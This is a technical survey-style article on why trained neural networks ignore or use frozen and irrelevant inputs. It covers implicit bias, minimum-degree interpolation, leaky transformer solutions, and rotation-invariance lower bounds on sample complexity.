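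If the labels are noisy, or if the network can't fit them exactly, mini-batch SGD keeps moving the weights among solutions with about the same loss, even after the loss has stopped falling. In a two-layer diagonal linear network, this movement brings the first-layer weights of unrelated inputs close to zero after a number of steps proportional to B/η², where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. This is a clear example of implicit bias, a training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with equal training loss.

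In one experiment, Beneventano and colleagues trained networks from the same initial weights to compute the sine of the sum of a few of their inputs. All the networks reached a similar loss, but only those trained with small batches had first-layer weights concentrated on the relevant inputs.

For out-of-distribution generalisation, it often doesn't matter which layer removes an input's effect. A zero weight anywhere in the input's chain makes the output independent of that input, whatever value it takes later. The mechanism matters more when several neurons keep nonzero weights on an unrelated input and their effects cancel. With ReLU, a change in the input can switch some of these neurons on and others off, so effects that cancel on the training data may not cancel elsewhere.

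The mathematics is also weakest for ReLU. The terms above average out over all the training examples, but a ReLU neuron learns only from examples that activate it. The unrelated input may correlate with the remaining error on that subset, and then its weight can grow, which is the beginning of what later work calls feature contamination. In their ReLU experiments, Beneventano and colleagues saw the weights on unrelated inputs vanish for some neurons but not for others. They prove that with weight decay, these first-layer weights shrink to zero exponentially in both linear and ReLU networks, provided the input is balanced for every value of the informative ones. For inputs that are always zero, their result agrees with the calculation above: the weights vanish if and only if there is weight decay.

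The definition of an unrelated input for linear networks is also weaker than the everyday one, because it requires only zero correlation with the label. If the label is x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the correlation is zero even though x completely determines the label. A linear network would be right to drop x because it can't use x to predict the label, but a ReLU network could.

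### Starting from very small weights

Izmailov and colleagues' experiment suggests that small initial weights are much of the reason trained networks ignore uninformative inputs. Separate theoretical work explains what happens to the other weights when the initial weights are small. Maennel and colleagues described the main effect informally in 2018, and two teams later proved versions of it for two-layer networks.

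While all the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero on every photo, so the errors are nearly constant and each neuron evolves almost independently of the others. Let y_i be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. With the logistic loss, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, a neuron with incoming weights v follows the function

G(v) = (1/2n) · Σ y_i · ReLU(v·x_i),

which measures how well its output matches the labels. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns toward directions where G is high, and one with a negative outgoing weight toward directions where G is low. Turning is fast compared with growing, so the neurons cluster around a few directions before they have any noticeable effect on the output.

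*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) also compares the growth rates. It shows that in the limit of very small initial weights, each neuron either ends up near a direction where |G| is largest or remains negligible by comparison. The set of directions depends on the data but not on the number of neurons. Simplicity here means that the non-negligible neurons point in few distinct directions. The result requires no structural conditions on the training data, but it assumes a slightly smoothed ReLU, an odd number of input dimensions, incoming and outgoing weights of equal size at the start, and gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps).

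Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, use the ordinary ReLU and cover regression as well. They give an explicit threshold for how small the initial weights must be, which doesn't depend on the number of neurons. But they assume that G has no saddle points and that the data come from a distribution with a density, so no exact value has positive probability. They also show that on one simple dataset, alignment leaves the neurons covering too few directions, and the network never fits the data, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited time. In follow-up work, they found only two such directions for a linear data model, given enough training examples.

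Frozen inputs violate the density assumption, since they take one value with probability 1. If the value is 0, the input's weights never move, so we can delete the input and apply the theorem to the rest. If it isn't 0, the theorem doesn't apply as stated. The assumption is there to exclude coincidences in the data, so a repaired proof seems plausible, but someone would still have to write it. Tsoy and Konstantinov's theorem doesn't have this problem.

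If a green channel is frozen at 0, the alignment results imply that neurons cluster around directions with no green component. This is because the gradient of G is a weighted sum of training inputs, all of which have a green value of 0. If the initial weights are around 0.001 and the useful weights grow to around 1, the green weights are still around 0.001 at the end. Training from small weights therefore makes the green channel relatively unimportant, even without a penalty on weights.

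Gradient descent can learn an XOR rule when the data require one. Tsoy and Konstantinov also study datasets whose labels follow an XOR pattern in two inputs that both vary, and describe how the network comes to fit them. Their account relies on an assumption about a four-neuron network that they checked by experiment. When a pixel is frozen, the network can fit the data without an XOR rule.

### The maximum margin

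The logistic loss keeps falling as a correct classifier's weights grow, and never reaches zero. Training without weight decay therefore continues to enlarge the weights after the classifier labels every photo correctly. In 2018, Soudry and colleagues proved that if a linear boundary can separate the data, the *direction* of a linear classifier's weight vector converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training examples. This holds for any initial weights, provided the learning rate is small enough. Boursier and Flammarion note that a similar result holds for classification with ReLU networks, where the learned classifier is proportional to the one that achieves a given margin with the smallest weights.

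An input that is always 0 contributes nothing to the margin, so the smallest weights that achieve a given margin put zero weight on that input. Gradient descent leaves the input's weight at its initial value while the other weights keep growing, so its share of the total shrinks toward zero. The other weights grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles them and halves the share.

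If the input is frozen at another value, a maximum-margin classifier can fail badly. Suppose a single number summarises the animal, 1 for every cat and 3 for every dog, and a second input is always 2. The classifier needs a positive score for dogs and a negative one for cats. If we treat the bias as the weight of a constant input, as many proofs do, the maximum-margin score is

1 × (animal) − 0.8 × (frozen input) − 0.4.

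In training, the classifier gives cats −1 and dogs +1. If the frozen input then changes to 0, cats get 0.6 and dogs 2.6, so the classifier labels every cat a dog. This happens because it used the frozen input as a source of bias. Subtracting each input's training average before training would have prevented this, because the frozen input would then be 0 throughout training and have no weight.

So even in a linear model, the maximum-margin principle doesn't by itself explain why networks ignore frozen features, because whether they do depends on which value encodes the frozen state. Aaronson and colleagues leave the role of the maximum margin in OOD generalisation as an open problem.

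### Do architecture and weight decay enforce sparsity?

Aaronson suggested in his 2023 slides that they do. In the 2026 paper, he, Lee and Li define a k-sparse rule as one that depends on at most k of the n inputs. They prove that with enough training data, every k-sparse rule that fits the data also works on any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the inputs used by either that rule or the true one. The other inputs may change arbitrarily. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent finds such a rule, and the paper doesn't mention weight decay.

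Its experiment uses a different penalty, the sum of the *absolute values* of the weights (an L1 penalty), which sets many weights to exactly zero. Aaronson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and tested it on data from Texas. With about 102 of the 711 columns in use, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 702 columns, it was 87.6% in California but only 77.3% in Texas. The sparsest classifier, with 8 columns, got 81.7% in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues present this as an association between sparsity and out-of-distribution accuracy, not a test of their theorem.

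Weight decay penalises the sum of the *squares*, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose a hundred pixels carry the same information and their weights must add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one pixel gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while giving each pixel a weight of 0.01 gives a penalty of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. Weight decay therefore spreads the weight over all hundred, whereas an L1 penalty is 1 in both cases. Spreading the weight protects well against a change in one pixel, because the output then moves only a hundredth as much as it would if the rule relied on that pixel alone. A photo classifier that is insensitive to the top-left pixel can still depend on all the others, so it would be odd to call it sparse in its inputs.

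The sparsity theorem also has a stricter definition of using an input. Under that definition, a green weight of 0.003 is enough to make the rule depend on the green channel, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about yellow-pixel photos. Gradient descent without weight decay leaves such a weight in practically every neuron. The weight is harmless, but the theorem does not distinguish it from a full XOR rule.

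Aaronson's remark is more accurate if we consider architecture and weight decay together. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's outgoing weight a by a positive number and dividing its incoming weights w by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Weight decay favours the scaling that minimises ½(a² + ‖w‖²), and this minimum equals the neuron's strength, |a|·‖w‖. Summed over neurons, this is an L1 penalty on their strengths, so it favours few active neurons, each of which may still use every pixel. In a diagonal network, where each input has its own chain of weights, the same calculation gives an L1 penalty on the inputs themselves. The architecture therefore determines whether weight decay favours using few neurons or few inputs.

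## A theorem about networks trained with one input frozen

The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues applies only once training has found a rule that leaves out the top-left pixel. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* that a few simple kinds of network approach such a rule. They train networks on every string of +1s and −1s in one part of the input space, withhold the rest, and ask which of the many functions that fit the training data the network has learned. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) studied the special case where one input is frozen at +1 during training and all strings in which it is −1 are withheld.

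### Functions as sums of products

We can write any function of n such inputs as a sum of products of inputs, each with its own coefficient. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Mathematicians call this the Fourier–Walsh expansion. It has one product for each set of inputs, and the empty set gives the constant 1. A product's coefficient is the average, over all 2ⁿ strings, of the function times the product. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it.

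A function's degree profile lists, from the highest degree to the lowest, the sum of the squared coefficients of all products of each degree. For the majority vote it is (¼, 0, ¾, 0). One profile is lower than another if it has the smaller number at the first place where they differ. The minimum-degree interpolator is the function with the lowest profile among those that fit the training data. There is only one, because if two different functions tied for the lowest profile, their average would also fit the data and have a lower profile.

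Suppose x₁ is frozen at +1 and the labels come from x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄. The functions x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ both fit, and both have degree 2, but the second has the lower profile. In general, replacing the frozen input with its training value wherever it occurs in the target function gives the minimum-degree interpolator. The result doesn't depend on the frozen input, which is what we want from the cat-or-dog classifier.

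### Which networks the proofs cover

The most general proof is about the random features model, a two-layer network whose first-layer weights and biases keep their random initial values, drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/n. Training adjusts only the output weights. If these start at zero and the loss is the squared error, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights. Abbe and colleagues assume that the target depends on a fixed number of inputs, and prove that the learned function approaches the minimum-degree interpolator as first the number of neurons and then n goes to infinity. This holds whichever combinations of the relevant inputs are withheld from training, so it covers the case of a frozen input. The proof requires an activation function that they call "strongly expressive", which ReLU is not.

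The proof uses the fact that random neurons contain very little of any high-degree product. Building a degree-k product with a fixed coefficient requires output weights whose squares sum to order nᵏ, so the model uses a product that requires a smaller sum whenever one fits the data equally well.

The other two proofs concern linear networks with one frozen input. In a diagonal network with at least two layers and a bias at the output, we can make the frozen input's final coefficient as small as we like by starting with small enough weights. The same is true of a two-layer fully connected network if the outgoing weights start large enough relative to the incoming ones. As the previous section showed, a frozen input acts as an extra bias. At the start of training, the gradient on the output bias has a constant size, while the gradients on all other weights shrink with the initial scale. The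 output bias therefore learns the constant part of the target before the frozen input's weights have grown.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that this result also holds for deeper linear networks, and an experiment with four layers is consistent with that. The result does not hold for a single layer. According to the formula in the 2022 paper, linear regression from small initial weights splits the constant equally between the bias and the frozen input.

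A linear network can't compute the product of two inputs, so these two results don't apply to the XOR rule. They show only that the network won't use the pixel as a source of bias. Of the three proofs, only the random features proof addresses the puzzle, and it doesn't cover networks in which every layer is trained.

### The red pixel as a mixture of two rules

Let x₁ be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let x₂ be +1 for a red pixel and −1 for a yellow one. In this notation XOR is multiplication, so the wanted rule is x₁ and the XOR rule is x₁x₂. As long as the pixel is red, every mixture

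a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₁x₂

equals x₁ and fits the training data. When the pixel turns yellow, the output becomes a·x₁ − (1 − a)·x₁ = (2a − 1)·x₁. If we take the sign of the output as the answer, the network gets every yellow-pixel photo right when a is above ½ and every one wrong when a is below ½. At exactly ½ the output is 0. So the network doesn't have to ignore the pixel. It only has to put more than half of the weight on the rule that does.

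The theorem implies that a tends to 1 for the random features model, but it gives no formula. The formula below is derived here, starting from an expression in Abbe and colleagues' proof, and is not a published result.

With infinitely many neurons, the random features model becomes a kernel method, a learner that depends on its neurons only through a measure of similarity between inputs. Each product then has an eigenvalue, which here is the average of its squared coefficient in one random neuron. No input is special, so all products of degree k have the same eigenvalue λₖ. (*Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (2021) uses the same symmetry for every kernel that depends only on the inner product of two strings.) Among all functions that fit the data, the method chooses the one that minimises

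Σ (coefficient of the product)² / (eigenvalue of the product).

For the mixture, this is a²/λ₁ + (1 − a)²/λ₂. Setting the derivative to zero gives a/λ₁ = (1 − a)/λ₂, and therefore

a = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂).

(A function that fits could also contain a multiple of 1 − x₂, which is zero while the pixel is red. That would only add to the sum, so the method leaves it out.)

Abbe and colleagues prove that λₖ is of order 1/nᵏ for strongly expressive activations. The ratio λ₂/λ₁ is then of order 1/n, and a tends to 1 as n grows. An example where we can work out everything exactly is the activation (1 + z)². Expanding the square, a neuron with weights w and bias b has the coefficient 2w₁(1 + b) on x₁ and 2w₁w₂ on x₁x₂. The averages of their squares are (4/n)(1 + 1/n) and 4/n², which gives

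a = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

With two inputs a is 0.75, with fifteen it is 0.94, and with the 150,528 inputs of a small colour photo it is 0.99999.

If the activation is z² instead, the two coefficients are 2w₁b and 2w₁w₂. Their squares have equal averages, so a is ½ for every n, and the model outputs 0 for every yellow-pixel photo, however many red-pixel photos it was trained on. This is why Abbe and colleagues list z² as an exception to their theorem.

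ReLU falls in between. If the target function is a product of k inputs, the same derivation gives a = λₖ/(λₖ + λₖ₊₁). For ReLU, λ₁ is much larger than λ₂, but λ₃ is no larger in order of magnitude than λ₄. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues froze x₀ at +1 and trained on labels equal to x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅. The ReLU model left x₀ out of the first term, but gave x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients. A model with the activation (1 + z)⁶ left x₀ out of both terms.

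*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) proves a more general theorem: for kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks, the eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. But the theorem doesn't show which eigenvalue is larger when an input is frozen, because that comparison is always between products of degree k and k + 1, and one of those degrees is even and the other odd.

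The theorem also corresponds only loosely to photos, because it treats the animal as a single input or a function of a few inputs, whereas "cat or dog" is a complicated function of thousands of pixels. The 1/nᵏ scaling applies to fixed k as n grows, and nobody has shown that it helps when k is large.

### Experiments and leaky solutions

To see what happens when all layers are trainable, Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on every allowed string of 15 inputs. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, each position in the input gathers information from others through attention. In their main version, each position could gather information from all the others. On three tasks, each with different strings withheld, both this transformer and a random features model learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator.

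In their 2022 experiments, Abbe and colleagues trained networks on a function of 11 bits. The first three bits selected a window of up to three of the others, and the output was the majority vote in that window. They froze each of the other eight bits in turn and repeated each run 40 times. An ordinary network with four hidden layers and a transformer both came close to ignoring the frozen bit. An MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining positions and combining features, was worse at ignoring it. It gave about the same coefficient to the constant 1 as to the frozen bit, much as linear regression does.

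Abbe and colleagues call a solution leaky if it keeps some weight on a high-degree product that lower-degree ones could have replaced. For the mixture of x₁ and x₁x₂, the leak is 1 − a. In the 2023 experiments, the four-layer network and a "mean-field" network both learned leaky solutions. A mean-field network averages the outputs of its neurons, here 65,536 of them, so its output changes only if the neurons change substantially. Higher learning rates gave the four-layer network larger leaks, though these stayed below one half, and it couldn't be trained at rates above 0.2.

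When Abbe and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 15 to 40, the random features model leaked less, but the transformer, the four-layer network and the mean-field network leaked about as much as before. They had expected this, because networks that train their first layer can learn which inputs matter. So the factor 1/n in the kernel calculation can't fully explain why such networks prefer low degrees.

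The results closest to the red-pixel puzzle come from a transformer with causal attention, where each position can use only itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. Of the 16 inputs, one was frozen at +1 and another always equaled the label. Abbe and colleagues trained the network with and without position codes, which mark each input's place in the string. The table below shows five of their eight placements, with averages over ten runs. The fourth column is 1 − 2 × leak, the factor that multiplies the wanted answer after the frozen input flips.

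| Frozen position | Position equal to the label | Leak without position codes | Resulting multiplier after the flip | Leak with position codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.02 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the average solution gets every flipped input wrong by a small margin. People would not expect this failure from a photo classifier, yet this network differs from those that avoid it only in how attention works and whether it has position codes. In the other three placements the leak was at most 2%, and with attention in both directions it was negligible everywhere.

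The number of irrelevant inputs also matters. Abbe and colleagues trained the bidirectional transformer on a product of four inputs, one of them frozen. When the string contained only those four inputs, the network learned nearly the whole product, including the frozen input. When they added a few irrelevant inputs, the network learned to ignore the frozen one. They regard cases like the first as exceptions at the boundary, where biases specific to the architecture determine what the network learns.

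### When the product is the right answer

Suppose the true rule is x₁x₂, as in the swapped world described earlier. The training data are the same, so the network still learns something close to x₁, and it is wrong whenever x₂ is −1.

Abbe and colleagues show that if a network ignores the frozen input completely and the input becomes random at test time, half the mean squared error equals the input's Boolean influence. For a yes-or-no target, this is the probability that flipping the input changes the correct answer. The influence is 0 for a pixel that has nothing to do with the animal and 1 for either input of an XOR. By this measure, a learner that hedged with a = ½ would have an error of ¼ instead of 1 on the XOR, but it would do worse on the ordinary rule.

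Most researchers in this area want networks to learn logic and arithmetic, so they tend to see the preference for low degrees as a defect. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) calls it a substantial limitation for tasks such as the XOR of two bits. The preference can also produce strange outputs. If training never includes x₁ = x₂ = −1, the minimum-degree interpolator for x₁x₂ is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which equals −3 on the missing combination instead of the correct +1.

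The same thing happens in length generalisation, the ability to handle longer problems than those in the training data. Abbe and colleagues study a version in which the strings all have the same length but training strings contain at most r entries equal to −1. The target is parity, the product of k inputs. Among any r + 1 inputs of a training string, at least one is +1, so

(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)···(xᵣ₊₁ − 1) = 0.

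Multiplying this out lets us replace any product of r + 1 inputs with a sum of products of fewer inputs. Repeating the step gives a function of degree at most r that fits all the training data. For three inputs and r = 1, the function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. It is correct for strings with at most one −1, but gives −3 for strings with two (the answer is +1) and −5 for the string with three (the answer is −1).

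The minimum-degree interpolator's mean squared error on parity is provably larger than the square of the binomial coefficient "k − 1 choose r". For k = 15 inputs and r = 10, this bound is 1,001², or about a million, while always answering 0 gives an error of 1. A four-layer network trained on 15-bit parity learned less of the full product and more of the low-degree terms as r decreased.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies a learner that returns the least complex function that fits the training data, under a chosen measure of complexity. It proves that this learner achieves the paper's form of length generalisation for every class of functions where any learner can. Whether low degree helps or hurts therefore depends on whether degree is the right measure for the task. The result applies to an idealised learner that is computationally intractable in general, not to gradient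 descent.

No one has yet proved that gradient descent on transformers finds the minimum-degree interpolator. Lintilhac (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, notes that the evidence had been limited to experiments and much simpler architectures. His own theorem assumes a learner that finds weights around which the loss is flat, and shows that transformers then generalise well on low-degree functions. A possible counterexample comes from *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), which reports that transformers trained on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a local rule updates, computed the correct XOR for a pattern withheld from training. The paper argues that transformers are not limited to matching patterns, though it doesn't dispute that they often fall back on it. Since a local rule involves few cells, this result may resemble the four-input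 case above, where the transformer also recovered a product even though nothing favoured it.

### Inputs with more than two values

Pixels have many possible values, and there the theory becomes less reassuring. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, give a very simple counterexample. The target is the constant 1, the first input is frozen at 1, and every other input takes at least three values. The minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1. But a random features model with the activation (1 + z)² instead approaches

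⅖·x₁ + ⅗

as the number of neurons and then the number of inputs go to infinity. If x₁ later changes to −2, the output falls from 1 to −0.2 and has the wrong sign.

The eigenvalue formula shows where the fractions come from (again an original calculation). Each neuron contains the squares of all the inputs. If the inputs are ±1, these squares are always 1 and cause no problem. Otherwise they vary and the output weights have to make them cancel, so a constant is much harder to produce. Its effective eigenvalue drops from about 1 to about 6/n. The eigenvalue for x₁ is about 4/n, so x₁ gets a share of 4/(4 + 6) = ⅖.

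The activation function again makes a large difference. In simulations with 15 inputs, the coefficient on the frozen input was 0.37 for (1 + z)², 0.43 for ReLU and 0.007 for the S-shaped sigmoid.

Pushkin and colleagues recover a minimum-degree theorem for arbitrary real inputs by keeping n fixed and letting the random first-layer weights shrink to zero. The theorem requires a polynomial activation with no zero coefficients. It is weaker than the original because it limits only the highest degree, not the whole profile. Suppose x₁ is frozen at 1 and the target is x₂² + x₂ + 1. Adding x₁ − 1 times any linear function does not change the function's values on the training data and leaves the degree at 2. In their experiment, the model learned a function of degree 2 that depended on x₁. For the random features model, encoding an input's possible values as equally spaced points on a circle in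 the complex plane also restores the minimum-degree result as n grows.

Transformers gave mixed results. With inputs from −2 to 2, the constant target and x₁ frozen at 1, the transformer learned the constant and ignored x₁. In a second experiment, the inputs were −1, 0 or 1, the target was x₁x₂, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ was always 1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, but the transformer settled very close to

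½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

This polynomial has degree 4, but it equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ for all nine combinations of their values.

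## How architecture decides which features count

The results so far treat each input as a separate item that a network can use or ignore. Whether training treats pixels this way depends on how the first layer connects to them. Training doesn't treat pixels as separate items when the network has the simplest kind of first layer, in which every neuron has a weight for every pixel.

### Rotating the input

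Whether a rule is sparse depends on the coordinates. With two inputs, the rule "x₁ is positive" uses only x₁. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. In these coordinates, the same rule is "u₁ is greater than u₂", which uses both. With n inputs, a typical rotation turns a one-input rule into one that uses all n.

Rotating the input space here means mixing the pixel values while preserving all lengths and angles, not turning the picture. JPEG compression does something similar when it replaces each block of 64 pixels with 64 weighted sums of them. If we rotated a whole photo this way, the frozen pixel would no longer be a single coordinate, but a particular weighted sum of all the coordinates that never changes during training.

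Gradient descent on a fully connected network works equally well in either description. We can see why by replacing every photo x with a rotated version Ux, and every first-layer neuron's initial weights w_j with Uw_j.

1. Rotations preserve dot products, so (Uw_j)·(Ux) = w_j·x. The later layers receive exactly the same numbers as before.
2. The gradient on w_j is the average of δ_j·x over the photos, where δ_j is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's input. The δ_j are the same as before, so the new gradient is U times the old one.
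3. After the step, the weights are again U times what they would have been, and the argument repeats for the next step.

The network trained on rotated photos therefore gives a rotated test photo the same answer that the original network gives the original photo. Nobody rotates the initial weights in practice, but if they are independent Gaussians with the same spread, every rotation of them is equally likely. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove this for fully connected networks of any depth and width. Such a learner is called rotation-invariant, and it can't favour rules that use few pixels over the corresponding rules that use few coordinates of a rotated photo.

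It can still ignore the red pixel, because the first-layer weights on a green channel that is always 0 never change. But each gradient is a weighted sum of training photos, so these weights also never change in any direction perpendicular to all the photos. Ten thousand photos span at most 10,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of a small colour photo, which leaves at least 140,528 dimensions in which the weights never change. Some of these directions could be useful for telling cats from dogs, but training treats them just like the green channel.

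Li and colleagues give a simple example of how rotation invariance causes errors. Each picture has n pixels, of which one, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and the rest are 0. The label is the sign of that pixel. With fewer than n/2 training pictures, at least half of new pictures are perpendicular to every training picture. A rotation-invariant learner's answer depends only on dot products with the training pictures, so it can't depend on the pixel's sign in these cases, and the learner is wrong on at least a quarter of all new pictures. A learner that added up the pixels would always be right.

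### The price in training examples

In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) worked out how many training examples are needed when many inputs are irrelevant. He compared the L1 penalty with the L2 penalty (the sum of the squared weights, as in weight decay) in logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss.

Suppose some linear rule predicts well using r of the n inputs, with no weight larger than K. Ng proved that with an L1 penalty, the number of examples sufficient to get within ε of that rule's loss, with failure probability at most δ, grows as log n times a polynomial in r, K, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and a limit on the total weight. By contrast, for any rotation-invariant learner, and any ε below 1/8 and δ below 1/100, there is a problem where the label depends only on whether x₁ reaches some threshold, but the learner needs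 at least on the order of n/ε examples to reach error ε. Increasing n from a thousand to a million therefore doubles the log n factor in the first bound and multiplies the second bound by a thousand.

We can derive the lower bound from the VC dimension. If a rotation-invariant learner can learn the rule "x₁ is at least t" for any distribution of inputs, it can also learn every rotated copy of that rule. These copies include half-spaces facing in every direction, a class whose VC dimension grows linearly with n. By a standard result, the number of examples must then grow at least in proportion to n/ε.

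Ng's list of rotation-invariant learners includes logistic regression with an L2 penalty, support vector machines with the usual kernels, and neural networks trained from Gaussian initial weights. In his experiment, he trained logistic regression on 100 examples with up to 1,000 inputs, only one of them relevant. As he added irrelevant inputs, the error quickly approached 50% with the L2 penalty but remained very low with the L1 penalty.

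The irrelevant inputs in this experiment vary, so they are unrelated features rather than frozen ones. More data eventually separates them from the relevant input, and the theorem concerns how much more data this takes. A pixel frozen at 0 doesn't increase the amount of data needed, since all the training photos lie in the other n − 1 dimensions.

One might hope that the problem disappears once there are more examples than inputs. If the labels are exact, it does, because ordinary linear regression then finds the one relevant input. But Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, show that noisy labels bring it back. In their setting, the label is the first input plus noise of variance σ², and the training set contains q copies of n perpendicular inputs, each copy with fresh noise. Every rotation-invariant learner then has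 an expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of at least

((n − 1)/n) · σ² / (σ² + q).

With σ² = 1, a thousand inputs and 9,000 examples, this is just under 0.1. Always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to classification. A linear rule that uses s of the n inputs gives the probability of each label, and the training labels are drawn at random with those probabilities. With m examples, a rotation-invariant learner's loss exceeds the minimum by at least order n/m, even when m is larger than n. This excess arises because the labels are random. If the learner received the probabilities themselves, it could recover the rule exactly from more examples than inputs.

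Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a small change in the network reduces the excess loss to order s·log n/m. They replace each weight wᵢ with a product uᵢ·vᵢ, which gives the two-layer diagonal network from earlier, and train both factors by gradient descent, stopping early. This network can represent exactly the same linear rules as the original, so the improvement comes entirely from how training moves through them.

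### Which training choices break the symmetry

Li and colleagues list which choices preserve rotation symmetry and which don't. The table below combines their list with the examples above and Ng's remark about rescaling inputs.

| Part of training | Preserves the symmetry | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Gradient descent, SGD, momentum | Adam, AdaGrad |
| Initial first-layer weights | Independent Gaussians with equal spread | Uniform between −b and b |
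| Penalty | L2 | L1 |
| First layer | Fully connected | Convolutional, or a separate chain of weights for each input |
| Data preparation | Subtracting the average photo | Dividing each input by its own standard deviation |

Breaking the symmetry doesn't necessarily produce sparse rules. Warmuth and colleagues calculated the paths that different optimisers take through weight space in simple noisy problems. Rotation-invariant methods learn the signal and the noise at the same rate. Diagonal networks pass very close to the sparse rule before they start fitting the noise, so stopping early helps. Adam and AdaGrad, which give each weight its own step size, curve away from the sparse rule and fit the noise first.

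Adam, AdaGrad and the L1 penalty also preserve a weaker symmetry. If we shuffle the pixels of every photo in the same way, a fully connected network with independent, identically distributed initial weights learns equally well. Such a network may favour rules that use few pixels, but it has no information about which pixels are neighbours.

A convolutional network has that information built in. Its first layer applies small filters, each covering a patch of perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, with the same weights at every position in the photo. Later, a step called pooling takes the average or maximum of the results from many positions. A sufficiently wide fully connected network could imitate this by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the rest across positions, so a bound based on what the networks can represent will not separate the two. Li and colleagues used the symmetry of training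 instead.

In one example, the n inputs are independent Gaussians, and the label indicates whether the sum of the squares of the first half exceeds that of the second half. Every rotation-invariant learner needs at least on the order of n² examples to reach some fixed small error, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on n.

The n² comes from counting rotated copies of the rule. If a and b are the two halves of the input, these copies include the rules "a·Ub is positive" for every rotation U of n/2 dimensions. Specifying U takes about n²/8 angles, so the number of substantially different rules is exponential in n². Each label gives at most one bit of information about which rule is correct. The convolutional network squares every input, adds up the squares in each half, and learns one weight for each sum.

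Li and colleagues' theorem is stronger than Ng's in one respect, because it gives a single problem that is hard for all rotation-invariant learners. Ng's hard problem may be different for each learner, so his result doesn't rule out that changing the learning rate or amount of weight decay would make a given problem easy. Li and colleagues also tested a similar task on CIFAR-10 photos, with labels that indicate whether the first colour channel has a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks were consistently more accurate than fully connected ones.

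A second example uses the shuffling symmetry. The learner sees a row of n pixels with its ends joined, all black except for two white ones, and must tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Any learner unaffected by shuffling the pixels needs at least n/10 examples to reduce its average error to 25%. A two-layer convolutional network that fits log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples makes no errors with probability at least 1 − δ, so nine examples are enough for 99% confidence.

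### Rules that depend on a few directions

All this makes sparsity in pixels a less convincing explanation of what fully connected networks do. Aaronson and colleagues note that the coordinates of a dataset may be arbitrary and that a network's first layer mixes them anyway. They therefore extend their theorem for sparse rules so that it doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

A rule f is a k-subspace junta if there are a matrix W with k rows and a function g of k numbers such that

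f(x) = g(Wx) for every input x.

The rule can use only k weighted sums of the inputs, but each sum may include every pixel. A k-sparse rule is the special case in which each row of W selects a single input.

Let F be a class of k-subspace juntas with VC dimension d, and suppose that the true rule, g*(W*x), belongs to it. Theorem 5 states that for some constant C, if the number of training examples satisfies

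m ≥ C · (d/ε) · log(1/(δε)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule g(Wx) in F that fits them has error at most ε on every test distribution that meets one condition. Let A be the subspace spanned by the rows of W and W* together. The projections of training and test inputs onto A must have the same distribution. In directions perpendicular to A, the two distributions can differ in any way at all.

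The proof uses the fact that projecting x onto A changes neither Wx nor W*x, so the projection alone determines whether the learned rule and the true rule disagree. If the projections have the same distribution in training and testing, the learned rule's test error equals its error on the training distribution, to which the 1989 theorem applies. Theorem 6 only requires the projections to overlap. If their weight ratio is at least r, it suffices to replace ε by rε in the sample size. Another version covers labels that no rule in the class fits perfectly, and bounds the test error by (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class and λ is the smallest joint error, as before.

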